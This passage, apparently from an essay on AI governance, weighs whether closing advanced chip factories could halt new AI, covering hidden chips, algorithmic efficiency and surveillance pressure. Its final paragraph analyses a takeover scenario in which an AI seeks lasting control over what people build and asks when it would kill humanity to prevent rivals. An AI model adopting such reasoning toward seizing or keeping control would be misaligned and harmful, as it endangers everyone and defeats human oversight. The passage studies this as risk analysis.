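There is a good case that an actor could stop new AI by suppressing just the advanced chip industry, whose factories are few, enormous and very hard to replace. Barnett notes that new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. If weaker chips eventually became sufficient, secret factories might become possible, but they would still be larger and easier to find than the hidden data centers inspectors would be looking for by then. An actor that closed the existing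 factories would mainly have to watch for a few large construction projects. Hidden chips would also wear out, so this approach could get easier over time, unlike a treaty that allows production to continue.

Closing the chip factories would work only if algorithms improved slowly. If efficiency tripled every year, 200 hidden chips that still worked after five years could train a model that would take almost 49,000 chips today (own calculation), so the old stock could become more dangerous before it wore out. The closures would probably slow research by leaving fewer chips for experiments, but many important methods have needed only a handful.

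Closing "one industry" would also affect most of modern electronics, because the plants that make AI chips make processors for phones and laptops too. An actor that kept the plants open for ordinary processors would have to inspect what they made, and better algorithms might eventually make ordinary processors good enough for dangerous AI.

The possibility of training dangerous models on little hardware is the main reason to think that lasting prevention leads to control of research and then of society at large. Barnett describes the extreme case, in which a single consumer GPU is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues think monitoring private computers would be wrong, and they would restrict research so that nobody has to do it. An actor without that objection might monitor every computer, or every person able to program one. A worldwide ban on research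 would have to last as long as people could rediscover what it suppressed.

How far this pressure goes depends partly on the minimum computation a dangerous AI needs, which nobody knows. If it is well above what a private computer can do, an actor could leave most people alone. The length of the ban matters as well. A state seeking ten years of safety could concentrate on factories and large data centers, while an AI trying to rule out rivals forever would have to consider every way people might build one, including ways that use no modern chips.

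Even on the broad reading, an AI has a reason to keep lasting control over what people can build, but not necessarily to kill them. To conclude that it would kill everyone to prevent rivals, one also has to assume that it could manage without people and that killing them would be easier or more reliable than watching them. An AI that still needed human engineers would not meet the first condition. One with its own chip industry might meet both, and then neither the concentration of the chip supply chain nor the AI's narrow aim would protect people much.
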